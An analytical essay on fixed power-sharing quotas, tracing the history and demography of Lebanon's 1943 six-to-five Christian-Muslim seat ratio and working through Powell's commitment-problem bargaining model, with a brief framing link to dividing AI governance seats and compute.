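# Fixed power-sharing formulas and rapid shifts in capability: Lebanon's quotas and the division of AI seats, compute and benefits

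## What a fixed power-sharing formula is and why parties agree to one

In a power-sharing agreement, rival groups divide control of a government, or of another shared institution or resource, so that no group can rule another unchecked. Fakhoury (2014) notes in *Debating Lebanon's Power-Sharing Model* that scholars use the term for the whole range of methods meant to manage conflict in divided societies. Most of the literature concerns religious and ethnic communities within one country, but states or companies that share an institution can sign similar agreements.

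Many of these agreements contain a fixed formula, which is a rule that gives each party a set share of seats, resources or benefits and does not change when the parties' strength changes. Negotiators usually base the shares on the underlying balance, meaning the parties' relative population, capability or power, as it stands on the day they sign. That balance shifts when one community has more children than another, loses more people to emigration or grows richer. The mismatch is the gap between a party's share under the formula and its current share of the underlying balance. If a community with 40 per cent of the population holds half the seats, the mismatch is ten percentage points in its favour, and the community with the other 60 per cent is ten points short.

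The best-known fixed formula is Lebanon's, which dates from an unwritten pact of 1943 and gave Christians and Muslims seats in parliament at a ratio of six to five. Governments and developers may likewise have to divide seats on AI governing bodies, economic benefits and compute. Compute is the processing power that developers need to train and run AI systems, and it depends on specialised chips and the electricity to run them. The parties' relative capability can change within months, so a split that matched their strength at signing could be out of date before the institution's second annual meeting.

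### Offices, percentages and amounts

A share can take the form of a reserved office, a percentage or an absolute amount, and each ages in its own way.

A reserved office belongs to one group even if that group's size changes. Under the Lebanese pact, the president is a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. An office like the presidency cannot be divided, so a community that grows from a quarter of the population to a third cannot receive a slightly larger share of it. The parties can change the office's powers, rotate it among the groups or give it to another group, but these are all large steps.

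A fixed percentage share grows or shrinks with the total, but it does not change when the underlying balance of power between the parties does. If a council doubles its membership, a party guaranteed 40 per cent of the seats gets twice as many and keeps the same relative position.

An absolute amount, such as a number of seats, a sum of money or a number of hours on a computing cluster, gives its holder a share that changes with the total. If an agreement promises one party 100 units a year out of a supply of 200, and the other party takes the rest, the first party has half. Under the same agreement, it would have a tenth if the supply grew to 1,000 units and five sixths if the supply shrank to 120. An absolute amount therefore protects its holder against scarcity, but it is a poor choice for a party that wants to keep its relative position in something that is expanding fast.

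### Consociational democracy

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from the political scientist Arend Lijphart, who calls power-sharing among the communities of a divided country consociational democracy. Lijphart (1998), in *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, recalls that he took the word from *consociatio*, which the German theorist Althusius had used in 1603, partly because nobody else was using it and readers would have to attend to his definition. Consociational democracies share four features: representatives of all the important groups sit in the government, each group runs as many of its own affairs as possible, representation and appointments are proportional, and each group has a formal or informal veto over the matters most vital to it.

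Lijphart lists countries whose leaders set up a power-sharing system, from Canada in 1840 to South Africa in 1994. The list includes the Netherlands (1917), Lebanon and Switzerland (both 1943) and Cyprus (1960). He argues that the leaders did not copy an earlier agreement, except in South Africa. The Colombians who made peace in 1958, for example, knew nothing of the Dutch or Lebanese settlements. He concludes that power-sharing was the rational choice for people facing actual or possible civil strife.

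That is a strong conclusion to draw only from countries that agreed to share power. Horowitz (2014), in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, counts 78 countries with at least one serious incident of ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010. Only about 20 of them reached any agreement or regular practice of sharing central power between ethnic groups, even though he counts countries with just one power-sharing device. Nine of the arrangements proved durable, and between four and six achieved what he regards as a reasonable degree of sustained power-sharing. Not all 78 countries were divided deeply enough to need such an arrangement, so the rate of refusal is probably lower than these figures suggest, but leaders plainly find the logic less compelling than Lijphart does.

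Parties that agree to proportional shares must also decide what the shares are proportional to, and their choice greatly affects how the agreement holds up over time. The political scientists John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary distinguish corporate from liberal power-sharing. A corporate agreement names the groups in advance and assigns them quotas. Under a liberal agreement, voters decide which groups count and shares follow election results, so a party with 30 per cent of the seats in parliament might claim about 30 per cent of the ministries, whoever its supporters are. Lijphart calls the first pre-determination and the second self-determination.

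Only corporate quotas are fixed formulas in the sense used here, because a liberal rule stays constant but the shares it produces change with each election. Stojanovic (2018) identifies six corporate systems: Belgium, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Burundi, Lebanon, Northern Ireland and South Tyrol. All six have residents who belong to none of the main groups. Stojanovic calls them "Others", and the rules tend to marginalise them politically. The European Court of Human Rights has found that Bosnia discriminates against such citizens by barring them from standing for the presidency. A list of named groups has no obvious place for anyone who was missing, or too small to matter, when negotiators wrote it.

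The political scientist Allison McCulloch agrees with the critics that corporate rules freeze one configuration of groups in time, slow down the formation of governments and in some cases cement the divisions they were supposed to ease. But she also explains why it is hard to get groups to agree to the liberal form instead. They generally negotiate these settlements when group identity is most salient and divisive, and they are then unlikely to accept anything less than a guaranteed share. After a war, few leaders will risk their community's safety on an election result.

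There is some evidence that the guarantee also helps after the agreement is signed. *Iraq's Constitution of 2005* notes that scholars and practitioners tend to prefer power-sharing that is liberal and temporary, and that Iraq adopted this combination and has been in turmoil ever since. The article attributes part of the turmoil to the lack of durable power-sharing at the national level. Iraq is a single case, and too much else was going wrong there after the invasion for it to settle the matter, but it does show that flexible shares have dangers of their own.

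### The case for rigid shares

Horowitz says that majorities want majority rule and minorities want guarantees against it. Where people vote along ethnic lines, a party that represents 60 per cent of the population can win every election for the foreseeable future. This gives the smaller community an interest in a fixed share. A community that is large now but shrinking has the same interest, because it can foresee becoming the minority.

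Malaysia shows what such a community has to fear. Lijphart classifies it as a power-sharing system, but Horowitz argues that this is wrong because the country had no proportional shares and no minority veto. It had a coalition of Malay, Chinese and Indian parties, formed before independence in the 1950s, that pooled their votes because each needed the others to win. But there were more Malay voters, and the Malay party gradually gained influence over constituency boundaries. Successive revisions packed Chinese voters into large districts where their votes elected fewer members. After the ethnic riots of 1969, a new generation of Malay leaders imposed a different bargain. The Chinese and Indian parties stayed in the coalition throughout, but their communities lost the ability to affect many central government decisions. A fixed quota of seats or ministries would have been much harder to erode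 this way.

A quota offers that protection only if the stronger party cannot change it alone. Lijphart, drawing on older theorists of federalism, argues that a guaranteed division of power between the centre and the regions in a federal state can work well only if a written constitution states it clearly, neither level of government can amend it alone, and a neutral arbiter, normally a court, settles disputes about it. The same reasoning applies to shares held by communities.

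Parties also fix the shares to avoid repeated bargaining. If the division of ministries or revenue were open every year, every budget would become a test of strength, and each group would have reason to spend the months beforehand improving its position by disputing the census, courting foreign patrons, or perhaps buying weapons. Leaders who made concessions would face rivals in their own community accusing them of surrender. Horowitz observes that ethnic politics is a high-stakes game in which people strongly prefer the familiar, and a formula that everyone already knows suits that preference. Power-sharing may also make peace easier to reach. McCulloch cites research suggesting that parties to a conflict are 38 per cent more likely to agree to a peace deal if it contains power-sharing provisions, though that figure covers power-sharing in general, not fixed quotas specifically.

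### The commitment problem and the preventive motive

The most fundamental argument for a rigid formula comes from the theory of bargaining and war. Suppose two provinces, Hill and Coast, share the revenue of a port. Hill has the stronger army today, but Coast is growing faster, and both governments expect Coast to be stronger in ten years. If they fought now, Hill would probably win, but the fighting would wreck part of the port, so both would do better to divide the revenue peacefully, with Hill getting the larger share. Coast offers this division and promises to honour it permanently.

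Hill's leaders may turn down the terms even if they find them generous, because in ten years Coast will be able to demand more under threat of war, and Hill will have to give way. Coast's present leaders may be sincere, but they cannot bind their successors, or even themselves. They could pay in advance by giving Hill all of this year's revenue, but one good year may not make up for decades on a small share, and Coast has nothing else to offer that Hill can rely on. So Hill's leaders will attack if their share is likely to fall so far that they would do better by fighting now.

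Coast faces the commitment problem, in which a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Hill's reason to fight now, before its position worsens, is called the preventive motive. Powell shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the same mechanism can explain wars between states, civil wars and coups, so it can arise inside a country wherever the law is too weak to hold the stronger side to its word.

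In the example, Hill and Coast agree about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later, and neither is bluffing. Powell distinguishes this from the more common explanation of war, in which bargaining fails because each side misjudges the other's strength or resolve. Better intelligence would not help Hill, as it would in a case of misjudgement, because Hill's forecast is already correct.

Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when shifts in power are large and rapid. If Coast were gaining slowly, Hill would lose only a little each year by waiting, too little to justify damaging the port.

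A fixed formula is an attempt to supply the missing commitment. Powell compares the problem to a contract dispute. Both parties would rather go to arbitration than pay for a lawsuit if their chances of winning are about the same either way, but arbitration is of little use if the loser can ignore the award. Entrenched quotas, vetoes, constitutional courts and foreign guarantors are ways of making a power-sharing agreement binding. If Hill can trust them to preserve its share of the revenue after Coast has overtaken it, the preventive motive weakens.

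### How the guarantee turns into a grievance

Coast grows every year but still receives the share that suited it when it was weaker. The formula's rigidity reassured the declining party when both sides signed, but the rising party comes to resent it. The more reliably the guarantee holds, the larger the mismatch between each party's share and its strength can become.

Horowitz sees this pattern in the history of consociational agreements. Majorities accept them when temporarily weak, often after long violence, and regret them once they recover. The next generation of leaders, who did not negotiate the agreement, may have little patience with it. He reports more discontent among majorities than among minorities in Northern Ireland, Belgium, Bosnia and Burundi. In Cyprus, the Greek majority overthrew the arrangement in 1963, three years after it began. Lebanon differs from these cases because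 the population balance itself shifted, whereas Horowitz's majorities regained strength they had temporarily lost. The temptation to abandon the old terms is much the same.

Revising the shares by consent is difficult because the vetoes that protect a group's other vital interests also protect its quota. The group with the most to lose from a revision can usually block it, and has a respectable reason to do so. It accepted the agreement because its share was fixed, so it will see a proposal to change that share as the broken promise it feared. If its leaders come to believe that the rising party will soon be strong enough to abandon the formula anyway, they are again in the situation Hill starts with, where they have a reason to act first. Horowitz reviews several writers who think that such pacts should give way to something else once a country is calm. One of them, Timothy Sisk, calls for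 renegotiation but admits that it is hard to say how anyone would bring it about.

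## How Lebanon's quotas were set and why they were not revised

Lebanon's ratio of six Christian seats to five Muslim ones came out of two decades of argument about who was Lebanese. On 1 September 1920 General Gouraud, who governed the area for France, proclaimed the state of Greater Lebanon. It joined Mount Lebanon, an Ottoman province with its own regime, to the coastal cities, the Bekaa plain and the south. *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat* (Jaulin 2009) puts the Christian share of the old province at two thirds or more. Most of the added districts were Muslim, so Christians and Muslims each made up about half of the new state. France governed it under a Mandate, a form of protectorate that was supposed to end in independence.

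Because the split was so even, it mattered a great deal whether emigrants were counted. About a quarter of Mount Lebanon's people had left in the decades before the First World War, most of them for the Americas, after Asian competition made the local silk trade unprofitable. The great majority were Christians, so including them gave Lebanon a clear Christian majority, while counting only residents produced close to a tie.

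### The censuses of 1921 and 1932

Gouraud ordered a census in 1921 to decide how many seats each community would get on an elected council. Officials counted 555,454 residents, of whom 50.8 per cent were Christian and 47.7 per cent Muslim. (These and all later figures count the Druze as Muslims.) Officials also listed 130,784 emigrants. As a compromise, the authorities included only the roughly 40 per cent who paid taxes in Lebanon. These taxpayers were 82.5 per cent Christian, and adding them raised the Christian share to 53.4 per cent. Muslim leaders rejected the separation from Syria and called for a boycott of the census, so it probably missed more Muslims than Christians.

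Ten years later, Muslim politicians wanted a census. Abdallah Beyhum, a Sunni deputy, introduced bills for one in September 1930 and May 1931, hoping that new numbers would lead to a more even division of power. A researcher quoted in L'Orient Today's *Christians constitute 19.4 percent of Lebanon's population* says instead that the French held the census because Mohammad al-Jisr, a Muslim, wanted to run for president and they needed to know which community was the largest. Jaulin's account is more likely, because Beyhum's bills came well before the presidential contest of 1932.

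The census in early 1932 was fairly chaotic. Some Muslim leaders told Shia and Druze families to register as Sunnis, while others asked officials to record them as Syrians. The patriarch of the Maronites, the largest Christian community, complained that officials had registered Iraqis, Syrians and Palestinians as Lebanese. Muslim leaders made the same complaint about Armenian refugees. The two sides also argued over the emigrants, whom Christian leaders called full citizens who had helped make the country rich. Muslim leaders replied that most of them paid no taxes.

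Nationality law complicated the matter further. Under the Treaty of Lausanne of 1923, former Ottoman subjects took the nationality of the country where they lived, and for Lebanon the cut-off date was 30 August 1924. People who emigrated after that date were already Lebanese. Those who had left earlier had two years to apply for Lebanese nationality, a procedure known as the right of option. Officials therefore sorted emigrants by date of departure as well as by whether they paid tax, which is why several different "results" of the 1932 census are in circulation. Jaulin's tables give these four:

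| Who is counted in 1932 | Total | Christian | Muslim | Christians for each Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 793,396 | 50.0% | 48.7% | 1.03 |
| Residents, and emigrants who left after 30 August 1924 | 861,399 | 52.5% | 46.3% | 1.13 |
| The government's own figures, used to share out public posts | 875,252 | 53.3% | 45.5% | 1.17 |
| Residents and all emigrants | 1,048,383 | 58.5% | 40.4% | 1.45 |

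A ratio of six to five is 1.20, so none of the four matches it exactly. The government's figures come closest, and they are nearly the same as those in the row above.

Later writers often pair the total from one row with the percentages from another. *Religious Groups In Lebanon*, an article by the demographer Joseph Chamie first published in 1980, gives a total of 793,246, which must refer to residents, but a Christian majority of six to five, which residents did not have. An-Nahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019) pairs a Christian share of 58.7 per cent with the total of 875,252. That percentage belongs to the count that includes all emigrants, and Zawya's *New data sheds light on population changes in Lebanon* correctly pairs it with a total of 1,046,164. The Monthly's *Restoration of Nationality Law* (2025) gives 65 per cent Christian and 35 per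 cent Muslim for 1932, which matches no version of the census.

President Charles Debbas then narrowed the count to draw Muslim leaders into Lebanese politics. He ruled that emigrants who had left before the cut-off date could have Lebanese nationality only if they returned permanently. A January 1934 law admitted emigrants to the electoral rolls only if they paid taxes, and the rolls determined each community's share of seats in parliament.

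### The quarrel over seats in 1943

In 1943 General Catroux, who represented de Gaulle in the region, appointed Ayoub Tabet, a Protestant doctor, as head of state to organise elections. Tabet abolished the tax condition. He put on the rolls every emigrant who had used the right of option, including those who had done so in 1937 and 1938, when an agreement with Turkey reopened the procedure for a year. He then gave Christians 32 seats and Muslims 22, compared with 22 and 20 in the previous chamber.

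After an outcry, Tabet published his figures. He counted 1,084,421 "residents", 54.1 per cent of them Christian, and 159,573 emigrants who had opted for Lebanese nationality, 88 per cent of them Christian. Together the two groups were 58.4 per cent Christian. In 1932 Christians had been only 50 per cent of residents, but Tabet counted as residents everyone who had emigrated since August 1924.

Muslim leaders threatened to boycott the elections. Most Christian leaders, including the Maronite patriarch, refused any concession. The Muslim side turned to Egypt and Iraq, which could appeal to the British. British troops had helped the Free French take the country from the Vichy government in 1941. Catroux and the Egyptian prime minister, Nahhas Pasha, settled on 29 seats to 24. That ratio matched Tabet's figures for residents and excluded the emigrants who had left before 1924. The British minister,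 General Edward Spears, then suggested 30 to 25, or six to five, until a new census could settle the question of the emigrants.

The settlement gave Christians 54.5 per cent of the seats, less than Tabet's 59.3 per cent but slightly more than the 52.4 per cent they had held before. Muslim leaders had won the quarrel, but their share was smaller than in the old chamber. Jaulin concludes that population figures in Lebanon can be shaped to fit a political agreement, whereas most people assume that the agreement followed the figures. The events of 1943 support this, since each proposed split of the seats came with its own definition of who counted as Lebanese.

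### The National Pact

The seat ratio was part of a larger bargain reached in the summer of 1943 between Bechara al-Khoury, a Maronite who wanted to be president, and Riad al-Solh, a Sunni highly respected among Arab nationalists. *The Communal Pact of National Identities* (el-Khazen, 1991) describes an exchange in which Christians gave up French rule and Muslims gave up union with Syria. Solh set out the bargain's terms when he presented his government to parliament on 7 October 1943, promising an independent Lebanon with an "Arab face".

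The pact's division of the three top offices among Maronites, Sunnis and Shia was stricter than earlier custom. Debbas was Greek Orthodox and Tabet was Protestant, so neither would have qualified for the presidency under the pact. In 1932 leading Maronites supported al-Jisr, a Sunni, for the presidency, and the French postponed the election to keep him from winning.

The division of the top offices reflected the bargaining positions of 1943 at least as much as it reflected population. Sunnis were 22.5 per cent of residents in 1932 and Shia 19.5 per cent, a small difference compared with the gap between the offices they received, prime minister and speaker. El-Khazen argues that the Sunnis owed their position to what they could offer the Maronites. Sunni leaders were the ones who had rejected the Lebanese state, and their acceptance made it legitimate in the rest of the Arab world. Shia and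 Druze leaders had little part in the Arab nationalist movement, so they could not have offered the same thing.

### Whether the formula ever fitted the population

In *The Lebanese census of 1932 revisited*, Maktabi (1999) holds that there was never a demographic case for Christian dominance. In a passage quoted in The Nation's *The World’s Most Dangerous Census*, she writes that the Muslim majority on Lebanese territory "has been manifest and explicit since the creation of modern Lebanon". She therefore rejects the usual account, in which the formula was accurate at first and went out of date as the Muslim population grew.

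The figures for residents are closer to a tie. Christians led by 10,477 people in 1932, but officials had counted 31,992 Armenians as Lebanese residents, and without them Muslims would have been 50.8 per cent of the rest. However, not every Armenian was a refugee. Anyone who removes the Armenians should also remove the Syrians, Iraqis and Palestinians the patriarch complained about, and nobody knows how many there were. Maktabi is right if officials should have left the refugees out, but the majority was too small and too dependent on disputed cases to call manifest.

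Maktabi holds that the census rules let emigrants bypass the right of option. Jaulin disagrees. He argues that the decree of January 1932 put emigrants who had exercised the option in a separate register and did not change the nationality law. He also disputes the historian Kaïs Firro's claim that Christians would have been a minority if officials had not counted the emigrants. Jaulin thinks Firro confused the emigrants with 7,667 residents who were temporarily absent.

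Maktabi's main point still holds after these corrections. Christians were half the residents but received 54.5 per cent of the seats, so if residents are the right measure, they were overrepresented by four or five percentage points from the start. If every emigrant counts, they were underrepresented, because they made up 58.5 per cent of the total. The two sides had never agreed on which population the formula should reflect, and the six-to-five ratio let them avoid deciding.

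### How the balance moved

Lebanon has not held a census since 1932, so all later population figures are estimates. A government estimate for 1956 put Christians at 54 per cent and Muslims at 44 per cent of 1.4 million people. Fanack's *Population of Lebanon* wrongly calls this estimate a census. According to the US Library of Congress's Country Studies, critics objected that the figures came from a welfare programme that tended to leave out Muslims who lived far from Beirut. After the 1950s, the government published only national totals, with no breakdown by religion. TeachMideast's *The Maronites of Lebanon* reports that by the mid-1970s many people believed the Maronites were no longer the largest community, but they had no official figures to check this against.

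The most useful later figures come from Information International, a research firm in Beirut. According to An-Nahar, the firm found that the number of Christian nationals grew by 174.5 per cent between 1932 and 2018, and the number of Muslim nationals by 785.1 per cent. Applied to the firm's own starting shares, those growth rates put Christians at about 31 per cent of nationals in 2018. The Monthly, which the same firm publishes, put Christians at 36 per cent in late 2025. Christians are very unlikely to have gained five points in seven years, so the two figures probably come from different methods or populations.

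| Year | Population | Christian | Muslim | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | Residents | 50.8% | 47.7% | Jaulin | Census, with a Muslim boycott |
| 1932 | Residents | 50.0% | 48.7% | Jaulin | Last census; both sides disputed who was Lebanese |
| 1932 | Residents and all emigrants | 58.5% | 40.4% | Jaulin | Same census |
| 1943 | Residents and recent emigrants | 54.1% | 45.9% | Jaulin | Tabet published it to defend his division of seats |
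| 1956 | Official estimate | 54% | 44% | Country Studies | Poor; welfare records that tended to omit many Muslims |
| 1986 | CIA estimate | 24% | 75% | Country Studies | Wartime; an informed guess at best |
| 2018 | Nationals at home and abroad | about 31% | about 69% | Computed from growth rates in An-Nahar | One private firm's study |
| 2025 | Unspecified | 36% | 64% | The Monthly | Estimate in the same firm's magazine |

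The 2018 study gives the best basis for a yearly rate, because it covers nationals at home and abroad at both the start and the end of the period. Over those 86 years, the number of Muslims grew by a factor of 8.85 and the number of Christians by a factor of 2.75, so the ratio of Muslims to Christians grew by a factor of 3.2. That is about 1.4 per cent a year, which doubles the ratio in about half a century. Replacing the 2018 figure with The Monthly's 2025 figure lowers the rate to about 1.0 per cent. Comparing residents in 1932 with the CIA's estimate for 1986 gives 2.2 per cent, but the CIA's estimate is too weak to rely on.

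The number of Christian nationals grew by an average of 1.2 per cent a year, and the number of Muslim nationals by 2.5 per cent. Births probably account for most of the difference, because emigrants who keep their nationality stay in the count. Changes in who held Lebanese nationality must also have contributed.

Emigration added to this among residents. Of the 68,003 people who left between August 1924 and the 1932 census, 81 per cent were Christian. In under eight years, about 12 per cent of Lebanon's Christians had left, compared with 3 per cent of its Muslims. That would move the ratio among residents by more than 1 per cent a year even if both communities had the same number of children. According to MercatorNet, an opinion site whose numbers need some caution, Christians were 80 per cent of those who left from 1975 to 1984, but Muslims were 83 per cent of those who left from 1985 to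 1990.

If the ratio of Muslims to Christians grew by 1.4 per cent a year, Muslims would have overtaken Christians in about 1934 among residents alone, about 1941 with the emigrants who left after August 1924 included, and about 1959 with all emigrants included. By 1975 Christians would have been roughly 36 per cent of the population on the narrowest definition and 45 per cent on the widest, but they held 54.5 per cent of the seats. These projections are rough, since the rate surely varied over 86 years and not all the emigrants counted in 1932 kept their nationality. They do suggest that the official Christian share of 54 per cent for 1956 was too high, because the same method gives 51 per cent even with every emigrant included.

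The usual account and Maktabi's are compatible on these numbers. Measured against the resident population, the mismatch was between four and five points on the 1932 figures and about 18 by 1975. The formula favoured Christians from the start, but about three quarters of the 1975 mismatch came from later change.

### Why nobody revised the shares

The constitution described the sharing of posts as temporary. Article 95, as written in 1926, promised the communities fair representation in public employment and in the cabinet "as a transitional measure", and cited the charter of the French Mandate as one of its grounds. In November 1943 parliament deleted that reference, along with the other provisions that gave France a role, but kept the rest of the article, including the word "transitional".

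Neither version had an end date, named an event that would trigger a review or gave anyone the job of carrying one out. Henry de Jouvenel, the French High Commissioner in 1926, regarded the arrangement as temporary, but his preferred remedy was to give the mostly Muslim districts of Tripoli and the Bekaa to Syria, which would have left Lebanon with a large Christian majority. Lebanese leaders who feared for the country's economy and food supply stopped him. Émile Eddé, Khoury's Maronite rival, later revived the idea and also proposed moving part of the Muslim population. Those plans failed too, and the temporary rule stayed in force.

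Article 95 covered only posts and ministries. Electoral law set the number of seats for each community, and the three top offices rested on a verbal agreement that nobody could formally amend. A reformer would have had to change each of these arrangements in a different way.

Under Spears's compromise, the six-to-five ratio was meant to last only until the next census. But the government had to order the census, and the president came from the community that stood to lose from it. Khoury kept postponing it. Country Studies states that governments deliberately avoided a new count, and that the Maronites in particular feared that a Muslim majority would end their privileges.

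In 1946 the Najjadeh, a Sunni Muslim movement, was calling for a new census. Pierre Gemayel, who led the Phalange, a Christian party, replied that most emigrants owned property in Lebanon and paid taxes on it like everyone else, so they had the same right to be counted and represented. Including emigrants might well have confirmed the Christian majority, while excluding them would probably have ended it. The two sides would therefore have had to settle their 1943 quarrel over emigrants before a census could begin.

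Khoury himself said that nobody could reopen the ratio after the uproar over Tabet. He tried to preserve the compromise by giving each side something it wanted. To suit Muslim leaders, a nationality law of January 1946 required people of Lebanese origin to return for good before they could become citizens. That December, his foreign minister signed an agreement with Turkey that pleased Christian leaders by reopening the right to opt for Lebanese citizenship for two years. Khoury left the agreement unratified until he needed allies four years later, and his successor, Camille Chamoun, kept the procedure open until 1958.

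Muslim deputies held 25 of the 55 seats, so they could not change the ratio by themselves. They needed three Christian votes to pass an electoral law, and twelve to reach the two-thirds majority required to change Article 95. Three votes might have seemed obtainable, since candidates from different communities ran on joint lists and some Christian deputies depended on Muslim voters. For similar reasons, the political scientist Elizabeth Picard, whom Jaulin cites, thinks that observers of Lebanon pay too much attention to population shares. She points out that Muslim voters elected most of the Christian deputies after the civil war. But a deputy who voted to cut his own community's quota would have been easy for its other politicians to attack, and under Khoury the president controlled government policy and strongly influenced legislation.

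The seats were also tied to the rest of the pact. In 1949 Solh told parliament that he was willing to revoke the pact if the Christians wanted. Muslims would then no longer have been bound to accept an independent Lebanon. El-Khazen notes that some Sunni leaders were still calling for economic union with Syria in 1952. Christians who considered giving up seats could not be sure that Muslim demands would end there. This is the same commitment problem, except that the power to press further demands would have come from a majority in parliament rather than an army.

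Sunnis, like Christians, had something to lose. Dividing power by numbers would eventually have led people to ask why Sunnis held the premiership and the Shia only the speaker's chair. For a long time few people in power asked this. El-Khazen writes that the traditional Shia leaders were unwilling to press for better conditions for their community, which was also poorer and less organised than the others. That changed in the 1970s, when the cleric Musa al-Sadr demanded a larger share for the Shia in politics and the economy. By 2016, according to voter lists cited in The Nation, Shia were 29 per cent of voters, Sunnis 28 per cent and Maronites 21 per cent.

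Al-Sadr's demands came at a bad time. In 1943 the threat of a boycott had brought in British, French and Egyptian mediators who could press both sides to accept a ratio. El-Khazen sees no such credible mediator in the mid-1970s. He also argues that Muslim leaders tied internal reform to support for the Palestinian armed groups operating from Lebanon, so Christians could not concede one without seeming to concede the other. His account is more critical of the Muslim side than the Christian side, and it does not explain why the ratio was not revised in the calmer years before 1967. The ratio was still six to five when war broke out in 1975, and the Taif Agreement of 1989 replaced it with parity.

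The arguments have changed little since. Christian parties campaigned for a law that lets the descendants of emigrants reclaim Lebanese nationality, and The Monthly reports that they saw it as a way to restore some of the balance. Rabih Haber, who runs a private statistics company in Beirut, told The Nation that his firm has counted every Lebanese citizen but will not share the data. He defends the existing shares as a compromise between Christians and Muslims and says if the shares matched the true numbers, "Lebanon won't be Lebanon anymore". Maktabi replied in the same article that the present system gives the country an "exclusionary stability" and that people exaggerate the danger of a census.

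## When a fixed share becomes worth fighting over

Lebanon's quotas did not match its population for decades before the 1975 war, so a mismatch does not immediately lead to fighting. Fighting is destructive, and a party will accept a share somewhat below its strength to avoid it. Powell's 2006 bargaining model lets us calculate how far below.

### The tolerable range

This example again uses Hill and Coast, the two provinces that share a port's revenue. The total revenue is 1, of which Coast gets a share q and Hill gets the rest. If they fight, Coast wins with probability p and Hill wins with probability 1 − p. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the revenue, the cost of conflict, whoever wins, and the winner takes all that remains.

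On average, then, a fight is worth p(1 − d) to Coast and (1 − p)(1 − d) to Hill. Coast prefers its share to a fight as long as q is at least p(1 − d). Hill prefers its own share as long as 1 − q is at least (1 − p)(1 − d), which means that q can be at most p(1 − d) + d. Both provinces keep the peace while

p(1 − d) ≤ q ≤ p(1 − d) + d

The two limits are always d apart. Peace saves the provinces d, and any share that gives each of them some of that saving is better for both than fighting.

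Under a fixed formula, q stays constant while p changes. Solving the inequality for p gives the range in which neither province gains by fighting, from (q − d)/(1 − d) to q/(1 − d). If the provinces split the revenue equally and a fight would destroy a fifth of it, the range runs from 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If Coast's chance of winning rises to 0.7, a fight is worth 0.56 to Coast, more than the 0.5 it gets under the formula. If Coast's chance falls below 0.375, Hill would rather fight.

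The range depends heavily on d, as these figures for an equal split show:

| Fraction a fight would destroy (d) | Tolerable range for p | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.474 to 0.526 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.444 to 0.556 | 0.111 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.286 to 0.714 | 0.429 |
| 0.4 | 0.167 to 0.833 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

If a fight would destroy half of the revenue, neither province would start one over an equal split, even if it were certain to win. If a fight would destroy only a twentieth, a rise in one province's chance of winning from 50 to 53 percent would be enough to make fighting worthwhile for it.

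When shares are unequal, the smaller party needs a smaller gain in strength before it wants to fight. Suppose Coast has a quarter of the strength and gets a quarter of the revenue. With d at 0.2, the tolerable range for p is 0.0625 to 0.3125, so Coast wants a fight after gaining a little over six points, while Hill would have to gain almost nineteen. Giving Coast 30 per cent of the revenue would let each side gain the same amount before it wanted to fight. Apart from fairness, this is a reason to give minorities somewhat more than their proportion when the shares cannot change later.

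Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, extends the reasoning about fighting beyond armed conflict to strikes, lawsuits, and parties in office that entrench their policies against the next government. The reasoning applies whenever a party can secure something on its own and doing so wastes part of what the parties are dividing.

An advantage to striking first narrows the range. Suppose each side's chance of winning is f above its average when it attacks and f below when the other side attacks. The range then shrinks by f at each end. With f at 0.05, the range for the equal split is 0.425 to 0.575. If 2f(1 − d) exceeds d, no share will keep both sides from attacking. For d = 0.2, that happens when f is above 0.125.

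### Why the parties do not simply change the share

A share outside the tolerable range would not matter much if the parties could revise it. At p = 0.75, a fight is worth 0.6 to Coast and 0.2 to Hill. Hill can offer Coast 0.6 and keep 0.4, twice what it would get from fighting. Powell shows that conceding is better than fighting however large the concession has to be, because the party that concedes keeps the d that a war would have destroyed. Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that economists have long had the same puzzle about strikes. So when an outdated formula leads to war, something must have stopped the parties from revising it.

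One possible obstacle is that they disagree about who is stronger. Suppose Hill puts a 60 per cent chance on Coast's p being 0.6 and a 40 per cent chance on its being 0.8. An offer of 0.64 would satisfy Coast in either case and leave Hill 0.36. An offer of 0.48 would satisfy only the weaker Coast, leaving Hill 0.52 if Coast accepts and 0.16 if there is a war, an average of about 0.38. Hill therefore does better on average with the lower offer, despite a 40 per cent risk of war. In a model with this kind of uncertainty, Powell (1996) finds that the probability of war depends on the disparity between the existing division and the one the parties expect force to produce. Both even and lopsided balances of power can therefore be dangerous if the division of benefits does not match them.

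Leaders may also have something to lose that their community does not. Powell adds to the model a faction that governs one side and may lose office. Let Coast's p be 0.6 and d be 0.2, and assume that whoever governs Coast has to leave a fifth of the province's income to their rivals. If the current government has a 50 per cent chance of staying in office after a compromise and a 90 per cent chance after a victory, it will refuse any settlement that gives Coast less than 0.71, although Coast as a whole would accept 0.48. Hill will concede at most 0.68, so the two cannot settle.

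Powell argues that a deal always exists, even over an indivisible office such as a presidency. If Coast would win a fight over the office with probability 0.6, the two provinces could draw lots with the same odds. The draw is worth 0.6 and 0.4 to them, compared with the 0.48 and 0.32 they would expect from a fight. But the loser of the draw can refuse to accept the result, so Powell concludes that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem. Rotating the office has the same problem, since the first holder could refuse to step down.

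### The preventive motive in numbers

In a case without any of these obstacles, Hill and Coast agree about their strength and can change the shares whenever they like, but nobody can enforce a promise about future shares. Coast's chance of winning is 0.4 this year, and both governments know it will be 0.7 from next year on.

If Hill fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year. If it waits, Coast will be able to insist on 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which leaves Hill at most 0.44 a year. Even this year's entire revenue would not make up the difference for a government that cares about later years nearly as much as this one, so Hill attacks. If Coast's chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.6, Hill could keep up to 0.52 a year by waiting, and would wait.

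For patient parties the rule is simple. Write Δ (delta) for the foreseen shift in the chance of winning. By fighting now instead of later, Hill gains Δ(1 − d), the lost chance multiplied by what would be left to win. The fight costs d. Bargaining is therefore sure to break down if

Δ(1 − d) > d

With d = 0.2, that means any foreseen shift above 0.25.
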